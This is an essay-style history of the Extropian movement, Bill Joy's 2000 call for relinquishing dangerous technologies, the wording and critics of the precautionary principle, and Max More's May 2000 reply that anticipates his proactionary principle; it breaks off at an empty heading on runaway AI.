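# Extropian replies to technological relinquishment and the origins of the proactionary principle

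## The Extropians and the call they answered

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding about new technology. It presumes that people are free to innovate and requires anyone who wants a restriction to justify it, taking into account all the harm it would do and the benefits it would prevent. The philosopher Max More wrote it in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle of environmental policy, under which scientific uncertainty about a harm is no reason to delay measures against it.

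The dispute that led to the proactionary principle began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that some technologies were too dangerous to develop. Joy called giving them up "relinquishment". Max More published a reply the next month. He was then president of Extropy Institute, the organisation of a small, mostly Californian movement whose members wanted those technologies as soon as possible.

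### Extropy Institute and its principles

The Extropians were transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) traces the "humanism" in the word to the Enlightenment's trust in reason and scientific method, and its belief that people can improve their condition without supernatural help. The "trans" refers to going beyond the humanист reliance on education and culture to improve people, by also altering the body and the brain. Someone altered far enough would be "posthuman", no longer subject to disease, ageing or inevitable death, though More expects such beings to have other troubles.

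The movement began in 1988, when More, an Englishman who had come to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, and Tom W. Bell brought out the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word. Extropy is a metaphorical opposite of entropy and stands for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the first print run at 50 copies and the later readership at several thousand subscribers. An email list followed in 1991, Extropy Institute in 1992, the Extro conference series in 1994 and a website in 1996.

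The Extropians remained a small group. In *Extropy Institute*, a notice to the email list, More (1997) counted 165 people at the third conference. The Observer (1995) found members crammed into an apartment in Culver City and described them as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. The conference speakers were better known. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote in 1994, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave it in 1995. Kevin Kelly, executive editor of Wired, spoke in 1997.

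More drew up the movement's principles in 1990 and kept revising them. The text current when Joy wrote was version 3.0, which More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, arranged under seven heads:

- Perpetual progress: no fixed limit, biological or political, on how long people live or how capable they become, and eventual expansion into space.
- Self-transformation: each person works at becoming better, morally and intellectually as well as physically, and may augment body and brain to do it.
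- Practical optimism: expecting good results and acting to bring them about, without blind faith or resignation.
- Intelligent technology: using science to get past inherited limits, and valuing technology for its results, never for its own sake.
- Open society: free speech, freedom to experiment, the rule of law and dispersed power, with no blueprint for a perfect society.
- Self-direction: individuals think for themselves, run their own lives and answer for the results.
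- Rational thinking: every belief stays open to criticism, the Extropians' own included.

The 1995 version had only five principles. One of them, spontaneous order, included outright praise for the free market and the hope of a society that had replaced democracy with "a polycentric system of distributed power". More (1998) sent the new draft to the email list in a notice titled *Extropian Principles 3.0*, where he said he wanted a more sober style. In a second notice with the same title (1998), he announced that open society had replaced spontaneous order.

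The members' politics probably changed less than the wording. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of them and wrote as a critic, reported in September 2000 that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. More later made the milder claim that "many and perhaps most" transhumanists were broadly libertarian through the 1990s.

More discusses dangerous technology only briefly in the 1998 text. He favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and in the same sentence refuses to stifle progress or to "cringe before the unfamiliar". Elsewhere he calls Extropians "radical in intent but cautious in approach", explaining that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. Joy would later use the same premise to argue for stopping, whereas More used it to argue against central planning. Since nobody can foresee the effects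 of a grand design, More thought it better for many people to try many small improvements at once, voluntarily, and keep what works.

That method depends on failed experiments harming only the people who agreed to them. Under the heading of self-direction, More claims the freedom to weigh risks and benefits for oneself and to bear the outcome, and the open society he describes lets people try any idea "with the consent of those involved". A self-replicating microbe or machine that spread would harm people who had not consented. The 1998 principles do not address this case, which was Joy's greatest concern.

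### Nanotechnology and the Foresight Institute

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with molecular machines, some of which might copy themselves. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea of working at that scale in a 1959 lecture. *Engines of Creation* (1986), by Eric Drexler, extended the idea to a future in which "assemblers", machines that put molecules together to order, would make almost any product cheaply and cure almost any disease. Self-copying would soon make the machines very cheap, but it is also the source of the worst danger. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria tougher than natural ones might spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a threat that people in the field came to call the grey goo problem.

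Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for advanced technologies, especially nanotechnology. It was separate from Extropy Institute and had more scientific standing. The Nobel laureate Steven Chu gave the keynote at its November 1998 conference, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). But the two organisations drew on many of the same people. Max More invited comments on his draft principles through Foresight's annotation software. Drexler gave the keynote at the 1997 Extro conference, and Peterson spoke there on high-tech environmentalism. In his diary of the conference, *my EXTRO 3 perspective*, Bishop (1997) writes that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle told him over lunch, with Drexler at the table, that his paper for the next Foresight conference had not been rejected. Foresight later produced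 its own answer to Joy's essay, a set of safety guidelines.

### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics pose a different threat from twentieth-century weapons because their products, unlike bombs, can replicate. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely held information, whereas knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction. Joy thought defences would come too late and could be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. For example, Drexler's proposed shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. Escaping into space would leave most people behind. Joy concluded that the "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the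 development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

He modeled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and on the treaties that later banned biological and chemical weapons. He thought governments could verify it in a similar way, by inspecting laboratories and computer networks and by relying on scientists to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it. He acknowledged that the technologies he wanted relinquished were harder to separate into civilian and military uses than nuclear technology had been, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary commercial research on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

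It is hard to tell from the essay how much Joy wanted to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, and he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. That is well short of a ban on genetic engineering. But he did not specify which technologies should be allowed and which forbidden, and his definition of relinquishment covers the knowledge behind weapons and products as well as the weapons and products themselves.

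### Dangers on the programme before 2000

Joy admired Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. In October 1989 he spoke at the first Foresight conference and said that scientists could not do their work without worrying about its ethics. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, and he turned to software. In the summer of 1999 one of them told him that electronic components the size of single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

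Much of the rest of his evidence also came from authors whom the Extropians read and invited. A book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil first alarmed him. Kurzweil, by his own account an optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance" of coming through. Moravec had written that in a fully free market robots would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Goertzel quotes Moravec telling an interviewer in 1993 that the social effects of robots were "largely irrelevant", since people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. More did not share that indifference (his principles count benevolence as a virtue), but Moravec's *Mind Children* was among the ten books he recommended first. So was *Engines of Creation*, which has a part headed "Dangers and Hopes" that includes a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

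It is less clear how far the Extropians discussed such things at their own meetings. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, a page of past programmes, lists a 1997 talk by Drexler called "How to be Cautious and Conservative". According to one listener, Reynolds (1997), in *EXTRO-3*, Drexler made a case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He argued that you either sign up or don't, and the method either works or doesn't, and that you survive only if you sign up and it works. If that was the main subject of the talk, the caution in the title concerned one's own life. The title would then be poor evidence of a debate about runaway machines, even though it sounds like that of a lecture on restraint.

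The following day provides better evidence. In his second report (1997) Reynolds describes a talk by Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist and a regular in the movement, who warned that flying robots are easier to build than ones that move on the ground. Another speaker had just promised strong anonymity through encryption, and Chislenko said that with both technologies, malicious people might soon release machines to fly about and shoot anyone they disliked. This is close to Joy's fear of destructive power in the hands of a few individuals, though without the self-replication. The same day's panel on artificial intelligence, chaired by Minsky, asked whether machine intelligence would arrive gradually or in a "singularity", a sudden break once machines could design better machines faster than people can. Reynolds's impression was that the field was making no progress, and he records no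 discussion of what might go wrong. Bishop's diary mentions a private conversation with Chislenko that went further, about whether humanity would continue at all after a singularity.

The fourth conference, in August 1999, gave objections more room. Its theme was biotechnology, and the organisers set up most sessions as debates or expert panels. Speakers were to argue over whether a longer maximum lifespan is desirable, what it would do to population and resources, and whether genetic engineering should stop at preventing disease. These questions concern the social drawbacks of technologies that work as intended. More's keynote was titled "Utopias, Dystopias, and Extropy". None of the titles suggests a session on an engineered plague, Joy's chief worry about genetics.

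The Extropians had also identified opponents well before Joy. In its introduction to the 1997 conference, the institute promised to protect the future against those "seeking to hold us back", and named religious fundamentalists, campaigners against biotechnology, extreme environmentalists and a "growing wave of Luddites", a name taken from the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Joy did not fit this list well. He had built some of the software the internet ran on, he believed that assemblers were quite likely within twenty years, and he took his account of their dangers from the Extropians' own reading list.

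More conceded part of the point in 2013, writing that early transhumanist discussion "tended to emphasize the positive" because the first task was to persuade people that such changes were possible at all, although the subject of risk was never entirely absent. Drexler did the detailed work on runaway replicators and proposed safeguards alongside his warnings. When Joy reread the proposals in 1999, he found some of them naive and thought the danger greater than Drexler had.

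## The precautionary principle from Rio to Brussels, 1992 to 2000

When Joy called for relinquishment, environmental law already had a rule for unproven dangers. It grew out of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. West German lawmakers followed it in the 1970s when they restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and the sea. In 1988 the environmental policy scholar Konrad von Moltke described the idea for British readers and translated it as the "precautionary principle". Its supporters had in mind cases where regulators had waited too long for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had shown that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

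Diplomats first took up the precautionary principle in talks on North Sea pollution. In 1987 ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was clear evidence of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act against persistent, toxic pollutants that build up in living things, "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reproduces both passages in an annex. Few later texts required as little evidence as the 1990 promise, though it covered only one class of pollutants.

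### The wording and standing of the texts

The usual point of reference for the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

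The Rio Declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. It uses the term precautionary "approach", which is softer than "principle". The United States has resisted "principle" in such negotiations because courts can treat a legal principle as a source of law. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities", and Principle 11 adds that one country's environmental standards may impose unwarranted costs on another, especially a poor one.

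The UN climate convention, also adopted in 1992, is a treaty. Under Article 3, its parties "should take precautionary measures" to prevent or limit the causes of climate change. The article repeats Rio's sentence about scientific certainty almost word for word and adds that measures should be cost-effective, to ensure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost".

The Wingspread Statement of January 1998 has no legal force. Thirty-two people agreed on it over a weekend at the Johnson Foundation's conference centre in Wisconsin, including scientists, lawyers, environmental campaigners, a farmer, a trade unionist and von Moltke. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. When a product does harm, the victims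 have to prove what caused it.

The participants therefore wrote that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They also wanted the procedure to be open and democratic, to include the people who might be affected, and to cover every alternative, "including no action".

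The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments concluded in Montreal at the end of January 2000, is a binding treaty on trade in living modified organisms such as genetically engineered seed. Under Article 10(6), if a country has too little scientific information to know how far an imported organism might harm its biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account, that uncertainty "shall not prevent" it from taking a decision on the import to avoid or minimise the harm. In practice, this lets the country refuse the seed. Other articles allow it to make the exporter carry out and pay for the risk assessment.

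The European Commission published its Communication a few days later, on 2 February 2000. The European Community's founding treaty already required environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle, but did not define it. In 1998 the European Court of Justice had extended precaution beyond the environment when it upheld a ban on British beef during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. It held that the Community's institutions may protect human health without waiting until a risk's "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent. The Communication was guidance on how the Commission meant to use the principle, and did not change the law. The Commission hoped it would also discourage governments from using precaution to disguise protectionism.

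This mattered because the Community had recently lost a case at the World Trade Organization over its ban on hormone-treated beef. WTO rules allow provisional health measures when the science is insufficient, as long as the government seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission took this as support for its view that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The WTO's appeal judges, however, had found the principle reflected in the rule on provisional measures but declined to settle its wider legal status.

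Under the Commission's procedure, scientists first identify a possible harm and evaluate it as completely as they can, stating what remains uncertain. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may do nothing, or take measures ranging from a research programme or a public warning to a ban. Any measure must be proportionate, treat like cases alike, fit with earlier measures, rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to revision as the science develops. The Commission ruled out aiming at zero risk, which it said "rarely exists".

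Costs were the contentious part. Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reported that, a week before publication, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of green groups, urged the Commission not to let financial concerns hold the principle back. The Commission kept the comparison of costs and benefits, but allowed for non-economic considerations and repeated the courts' view that public health outweighs economic interests.

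### Weak and strong precaution

| Text | How grave the threat | How much evidence | Action and costs | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty; no minimum given | Uncertainty cannot excuse delay; measures must be cost-effective | Not assigned |
| UN climate convention, Article 3 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty; no minimum given | Parties "should" act; measures should be cost-effective | Not assigned |
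| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Measures "should be taken"; costs not mentioned | On the activity's proponent |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) (2000) | Potential adverse effects on biological diversity, with health considered | Too little information to know the extent of harm | Importing country may act; costs not mentioned | Not assigned in this article |
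| European Commission, Communication (2000) | Dangerous effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Scientific evaluation showing reasonable grounds for concern | Authorities may act or not; costs and benefits compared, health first | Case by case; on the producer for drugs, pesticides and food additives |

Weak precaution permits action against serious harm despite uncertainty. Strong precaution requires action, or makes the innovator prove that the product is safe.

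The Rio Declaration states a weak version of the principle. Its language is mandatory, but it forbids only the use of scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, and a government may still decline to act because the remedy costs too much. The Cartagena Protocol is also weak, since it leaves the decision to the importing country, although its threshold of harm is lower than Rio's. The climate convention lies somewhere in between, since it provides that its parties should act, subject to Rio's conditions about seriousness and cost.

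Wingspread is strong on both counts. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classes it as strong, along with the World Charter for Nature. Under this 1982 UN resolution, activities "should not proceed" if their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". The Commission's position is weak as a general rule but strong for products that need approval before sale.

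### A modified crop under Rio and under Wingspread

Suppose a company wants to sell maize that makes its own insecticide. In one laboratory experiment, the maize pollen killed the caterpillars of a wild butterfly, and nobody has yet studied butterflies near fields of the maize.

A government that follows Principle 15 first asks whether the damage would be serious or irreversible. The principle probably would not apply to some dead caterpillars along field edges, but it would apply to the possible loss of a rare species. The company might answer that no one has shown any harm outdoors, but the government cannot use that as a reason to wait. The government then looks for cost-effective measures, such as a border of ordinary maize around each field, and it may reject a ban as too expensive. Unless some other law requires approval, the company does not have to prove anything. If the field studies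 are inconclusive, farmers go on planting, perhaps with the border.

Under the Wingspread Statement, the dead caterpillars are enough to call for precautionary measures, because the Statement sets no threshold of seriousness. *Debating the Precautionary Principle* (Myers 2000), a reply to critics by the Statement's sponsors, insists that these measures need not amount to a ban, so the immediate measure could be the same border of ordinary maize. But the company has to show that the crop is safe, and the review has to consider whether anyone needs it. If the field studies are inconclusive, the company has not met its burden and the crop stays off the market.

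So the two rules can lead to the same measure at first but diverge later if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, as often happens in biology. In *Use and Abuse of the Precautionary Principle*, the mathematician Peter Saunders, who defended a strong reading of the principle in August 2000, explains why with the example of a coin that lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does this one time in eight, a probability of 0.125. Statisticians conventionally require a probability below 0.05 before they call a coin biased, so the test shows neither that the coin is biased nor that it is fair.

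Saunders found the same mistake in research on modified crops. One paper's title referred to an "absence of toxicity" to swallowtail butterflies, but the researchers reported only that the caterpillars' weights did not differ significantly with distance from the maize or the amount of pollen. Such a result favours the company if critics have to prove harm, but means more experiments are needed if the company has to prove safety.

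More experiments reduce the doubt but don't remove it. If the pollen kills none of 300 caterpillars, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 3,000 caterpillars, that figure falls to about 0.1 percent. It never reaches zero, so approval depends on how much proof the regulator demands. Saunders's standard was proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, and he denied that anyone was asking for absolute proof. The Wingspread organisers were less careful, saying that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

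The choice between Rio and Wingspread would matter less in Europe for a product such as a pesticide. The European Commission pointed out that European law already treated pesticides, drugs and food additives as hazardous until their makers showed otherwise, and barred authorities from approving them, except for tests, while the risk to health remained too uncertain to evaluate. For most other goods, the burden of proof stayed with consumers and their associations, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the policy. A reversed burden of proof was thus familiar by 1998, and the Wingspread group added the demand to extend it to every activity that might do harm.

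### The critics before 2000

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest argument against this way of handling risk in *Searching for Safety* (1988), before any of the five texts appeared. He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He objected to the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that people learn what is safe largely by making mistakes, and that a society that forbids mistakes also loses benefits no one could have predicted.

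Wildavsky also thought that the same thing usually brings both safety and danger. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it over the years, so someone who avoids jogging because of the short-term risk ends up less safe. He argued similarly that richer societies are generally healthier, so a regulation that slows growth can cause deaths even if it removes a real hazard.

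He favoured anticipation for dangers that are likely and well understood, and resilience for dangers that are uncertain. This almost reverses the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is a reason for governments to act early. His view is close to More's case for many small voluntary experiments. But trial and error works only if people notice the error in time and survive it. They may not notice the harm from a pollutant in time if its effects take decades to appear, and they might not survive Joy's self-replicating machines.

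Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied a related argument to medicines in 1990. The US Food and Drug Administration can make two mistakes: approving a harmful drug or delaying a good one. The victims of a harmful drug are identifiable, and newspapers and congressional committees will want to know who is responsible for approving it. When the agency delays a good drug, people die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. Kazman concluded that officials who want to avoid blame will delay too much.

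This argument is about incentives and does not establish how many people die because of delay. It still bears directly on strong precaution, because drug approval reverses the burden of proof in practice. The two errors Kazman describes also match the two that Saunders found in a criminal trial, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Saunders thought that approving a dangerous technology was clearly the worse mistake, but that is much less clear for a drug that might save dying patients.

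Ronald Bailey, a science writer at the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked the Wingspread Statement in 1999. His article in Reason, *Precautionary Tale*, came out of a session on the principle at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Bailey compared the proposal to a "Federal Leaping Commission" that would forbid anyone to leap without proving that no living thing would ever be hurt. Testing a new plastic on every species is impossible, so he thought reversing the burden of proof would decide most cases before they began. The bioethicist George Annas, who supported the principle, agreed with him on this point, telling him that "whoever has the burden of proof loses".

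Several of Bailey's objections concern the Statement's wording. A researcher in the audience had remarked that science never "fully" establishes anything, so the Statement could apply to any activity. Another critic told Bailey that people could invoke it with no more evidence than their own fears. The text allows this, but its sponsors evidently did not intend it, since *The Precautionary Principle*, a fact sheet that Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) published two months after the conference, calls for substantial scientific evidence before anyone acts.

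Bailey also criticized proposals by one of the speakers, Jeff Howard, a former Greenpeace campaigner. Howard wanted innovators to show that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. He also wanted society to reopen "even the most fundamental of past decisions", and Bailey asked whether that included farming and fire. The Wingspread group had not agreed to these proposals, although the network had printed Howard's commentary alongside the Statement.

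The pesticide example in Reason is harder to answer. Pesticides have protected millions of people from disease and hunger, and some have harmed wildlife. The Wingspread Statement covers threats to health and to the environment, but gives no guidance for cases where reducing one threat increases the other. Bailey suspected that it was simply meant to put the environment first. That suspicion does not apply to the Rio Declaration, which puts human beings "at the centre of concerns" in Principle 1 and limits precaution to cost-effective measures. It does not apply to the Commission either, which required a comparison with the consequences of doing nothing.

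Like Wildavsky, Bailey thought that people find out what a technology does by using it. Nobody foresaw eye surgery or compact discs when the laser appeared in 1960. He wrote that nobody could have foreseen, either, that organochlorine pesticides would accumulate in animal fat and harm the reproduction of eagles and falcons, and that only experience led people to replace them with less persistent ones. The laser supports his view well, but the pesticides only partly support it, because much of the harm fell outside the group that made, sold or used them, and persistent chemicals stay in the environment after people have learned to avoid them.

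In July 1999 two bioethicists, Søren Holm and John Harris, gave the shortest version of the objection about learning in a letter to the journal Nature. They argued that uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one, so the precautionary principle would have stopped research at that point and prevented anyone from gathering evidence about the risks. This argument works against a rule that stops work over any possible harm, however unlikely, but not against the Commission's version, which treated research as a precautionary measure in its own right and noted that the law could permit even an unapproved substance for testing.

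Holm and Harris had attributed such a rule to their opponents. *More sorry than safe* (O'Neill, 2004) reproduces it. The rule applies to threats of "serious or irreversible harm" and demands measures that "prevent the possibility of harm" even if "the causal link is weak and the harm is unlikely to occur". The first phrase nearly matches Rio's wording, and the duty to act resembles Wingspread's. But the rule omits Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective, and none of the five texts in the table contains the words about weak links and unlikely harm. Holm and Harris wrote the rule's wording themselves, in a letter arguing against the principle.

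They may not have meant to caricature the precautionary principle. In a longer 2002 article they used nearly the same wording, presented it as a reading of Rio and Wingspread, and called it "fairly weak", which suggests that they thought it fair. Defenders of precaution, including Saunders and the Wingspread organisers, had replied in Nature within weeks of the letter. Despite these replies, O'Neill introduced the wording as "one of the most common definitions" of the principle in June 2004, when he interviewed a scientist hostile to it for the British online magazine spiked.

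## May 2000: More's "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future"

In the 1990s, critics of precaution had mostly argued about crops, pesticides and medicines, which people could test on a small scale. Joy wrote about machines that nobody had built yet, and with which people might not get a second attempt. His essay reached newsstands in mid-March 2000, and the Extropians began discussing it on their email list before most of them had read it.

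### First reactions on the email list

On 13 March Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, recommended the essay to the list as thoughtful and well informed, though "quite anti-extropian". Smith predicted that an overwhelming majority of people would side with Joy once they knew about the issues. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message sent to the list in June, describes replies from 85 readers in the magazine's July issue. The member who wrote it was disappointed that most of them sided with Joy.

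Late on the evening of Smith's message, Clark (2000) called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" in *Luddites are everywhere!* and was surprised only that a founder of Sun had written it. Within a day, other members replied under the heading *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* and disagreed with one another.

The programmer Hal Finney (2000) objected that Joy had considered how much was at stake but not how likely the dangers were. His example was the millennium bug. Many people, including Finney, had expected it to cause computer failures on 1 January 2000, but few occurred. He also complained that Joy ignored the dangers of monitoring everyone's research and the poor people who would die if economic growth stopped. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) called the essay a sermon. He thought its main intuition was that robotic descendants would not really be human, and he compared Joy to a grumpy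 grandfather who disinherits a grandson for being too different. Hanson's reply may answer Joy's fear of gradual, voluntary change, but it doesn't address his fear of an engineered plague.

Ken Clements (2000) expected Joy's essay to be a "watershed event" because a respected engineer was telling the public that molecular nanotechnology was coming. He still thought Joy's remedy was hopeless. In his view, the most important information in any technical race is that the goal can be achieved, and living cells had already shown that replicators are possible.

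A member posting as Zero Powers (2000) shared Joy's concern. Powers understood Kurzweil to put humanity's chance of survival at 50 percent, and wanted "a little more convincing" before voting to accept those odds. Robert Bradbury (2000) replied that an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival was more realistic and that slowing down would also lead to deaths. He worried most about "self-evolving AI's with no moral code".

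Two days later, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested questions for a radio interview in *Questions for Kurzweil and Joy*. One was whether relinquishment could work, since history seemed to show that people can only commit to not being the first to develop a technology. Another was whether government controls would slow military work less than they slowed the civilian uses that cushion the effects of new technology. As of 14 March, Max More (2000) had not yet read the essay. He offered to pass on comments to a private Wired email list that included Joy, and published his own reply less than eight weeks later.

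### Why More thought relinquishment could not work

Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) appeared under More's name on 7 May. He announced it on 18 May in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), which listed Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as fellow critics.

More begins by unfairly scolding Joy for ignoring earlier work on these dangers. As Smith had told the list in March, Joy had discussed Drexler's chapter on "engines of destruction" and given reasons for doubting Drexler's safeguards. But More's main objections, that relinquishment is unworkable and that it is wrong, do not depend on this complaint.

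Joy's plan requires everyone to agree to it. More replies that six billion people will not give up technologies that promise material comfort, cures and military power, least of all the many who desperately need the first two. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. A ban on Joy's three fields would have to hold for every company, government and hidden group in the world. More adds that if governments enforced the ban by coercion, a "utopian fantasy" would become a "frightening dystopia".

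The nuclear comparison shows that some countries will evade a ban, but a ban may still achieve something, since only eight states had nuclear weapons in 2000, fifty-five years after the first bomb. However, nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials, which Joy himself said the new technologies would not need. The ban on biological weapons, which Joy took as a model, is better evidence for More, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy had proposed inspections and ethical oaths, but he had little to add when Garreau (2000) asked him, for the Washington Post report *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, how he would personally stop the technologies. He mentioned Sun's struggle to be an ethical innovator and ended with "I'm trailing off here".

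More accepts some restraint. He takes from Kurzweil the idea of "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous designs while continuing to develop the field, and he mentions nanomachines that would stop working without a rare ingredient. He also credits Kurzweil with the objection that a broad ban cannot work. Kurzweil (2000) set out that objection in *Promise and Peril* in October, arguing that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

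Because voluntary restraint binds only the people who accept it, More concludes that partial relinquishment would disarm "the responsible" and leave dangerous abilities with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He calls this unilateral disarmament and hopes that Joy will not become another Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. He thinks open societies should instead accelerate, because only people with the most advanced knowledge can hope to defend themselves against attacks and accidents from outside.

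The comparison with disarmament fits a contest between states better than it fits the danger Joy had in mind. Joy had told Garreau that the problem would be "rogue individuals" rather than rogue states. Such people also live in open societies and can learn from what those societies publish. A country that leads in nanotechnology gains an advantage over a slower rival, but it also has more people at home who could misuse the technology.

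More's third objection was that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail. He left it for a separate reply, which seems never to have appeared. In a January 2001 post, *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, More (2001) told the list that the Extropians had dealt with objections "in several responses to Bill Joy", but he didn't name the responses.

The objection was promising. Finney had already raised the dangers of universal monitoring, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, whom *Responses to Joy in Wired* quotes, thought a ban was probably bad if its enforcers had to keep the forbidden technology. More would also have had to explain how anyone could police fine-grained relinquishment without similar powers, since Kurzweil wanted to supplement it with regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement.

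### From "others will not stop" to "we must accelerate"

If others will not stop, someone has to build defences. But this justifies open societies in speeding up the dangerous technologies in general only if the speed helps defence more than attack, and More does not argue that it does.

Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous replicator will be possible in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, leaving people exposed for 10 years. If everything goes twice as fast, the dates become 10 and 15 years and the exposure falls to 5, as More would hope. But a defence may need clinical trials, factories and public consent, which faster research does little to speed up. If the dates become 10 and 25 years instead, the exposure rises to 15. Acceleration shortens the exposure only if it brings the defence forward by more years than the danger.

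*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quantifies a related condition. In its model, accelerating science by a year means spending an extra year in a period when technology is dangerous. This reduces the overall risk of extinction only if it also lowers the annual risk by about 2 percent of its previous level.

Research has produced no general answer on whether attack or defence gains. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favours attack at low levels and defence at high enough levels. A program, for example, has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches long enough will find most of those an attacker could use. This gives More some support, although a society starting from low investment would have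 to get through a period that favours attackers.

Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), even a defender who invests in AI can lose an early advantage, because the investment also raises the return on the attacker's investment. Some defences work by slowing things down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of locking accounts and requiring human approval for risky actions, and finds it hard to predict how AI will change the relative speed of attackers and defenders.

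Biological weapons are an especially hard case for More. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), attackers have a significant advantage in biology because a pathogen multiplies while researchers look for a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. More declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered it "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, though he had just asked for faster work on deactivating engineered pathogens.

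His nuclear example doesn't support his argument here either. As *Superintelligence Strategy* notes, the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to intercept incoming missiles, but never achieved an impermeable defence. Nuclear states have relied instead on the threat of retaliation, which does little to prevent an accident or deter a lone attacker who is willing to die.

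The case for speeding up the defences themselves is much stronger. Max More also asks for this, and Kurzweil told Wired that fine-grained relinquishment would give people more time to develop them. If Yudkowsky was right that controls slow civilian work more than military work, a general ban could delay the defences more than the weapons. But defensive and offensive research are often hard to separate. A laboratory that learns how a pathogen works in order to disable it also learns something about how to make one.

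### Runaway AI and "embrace and extend"

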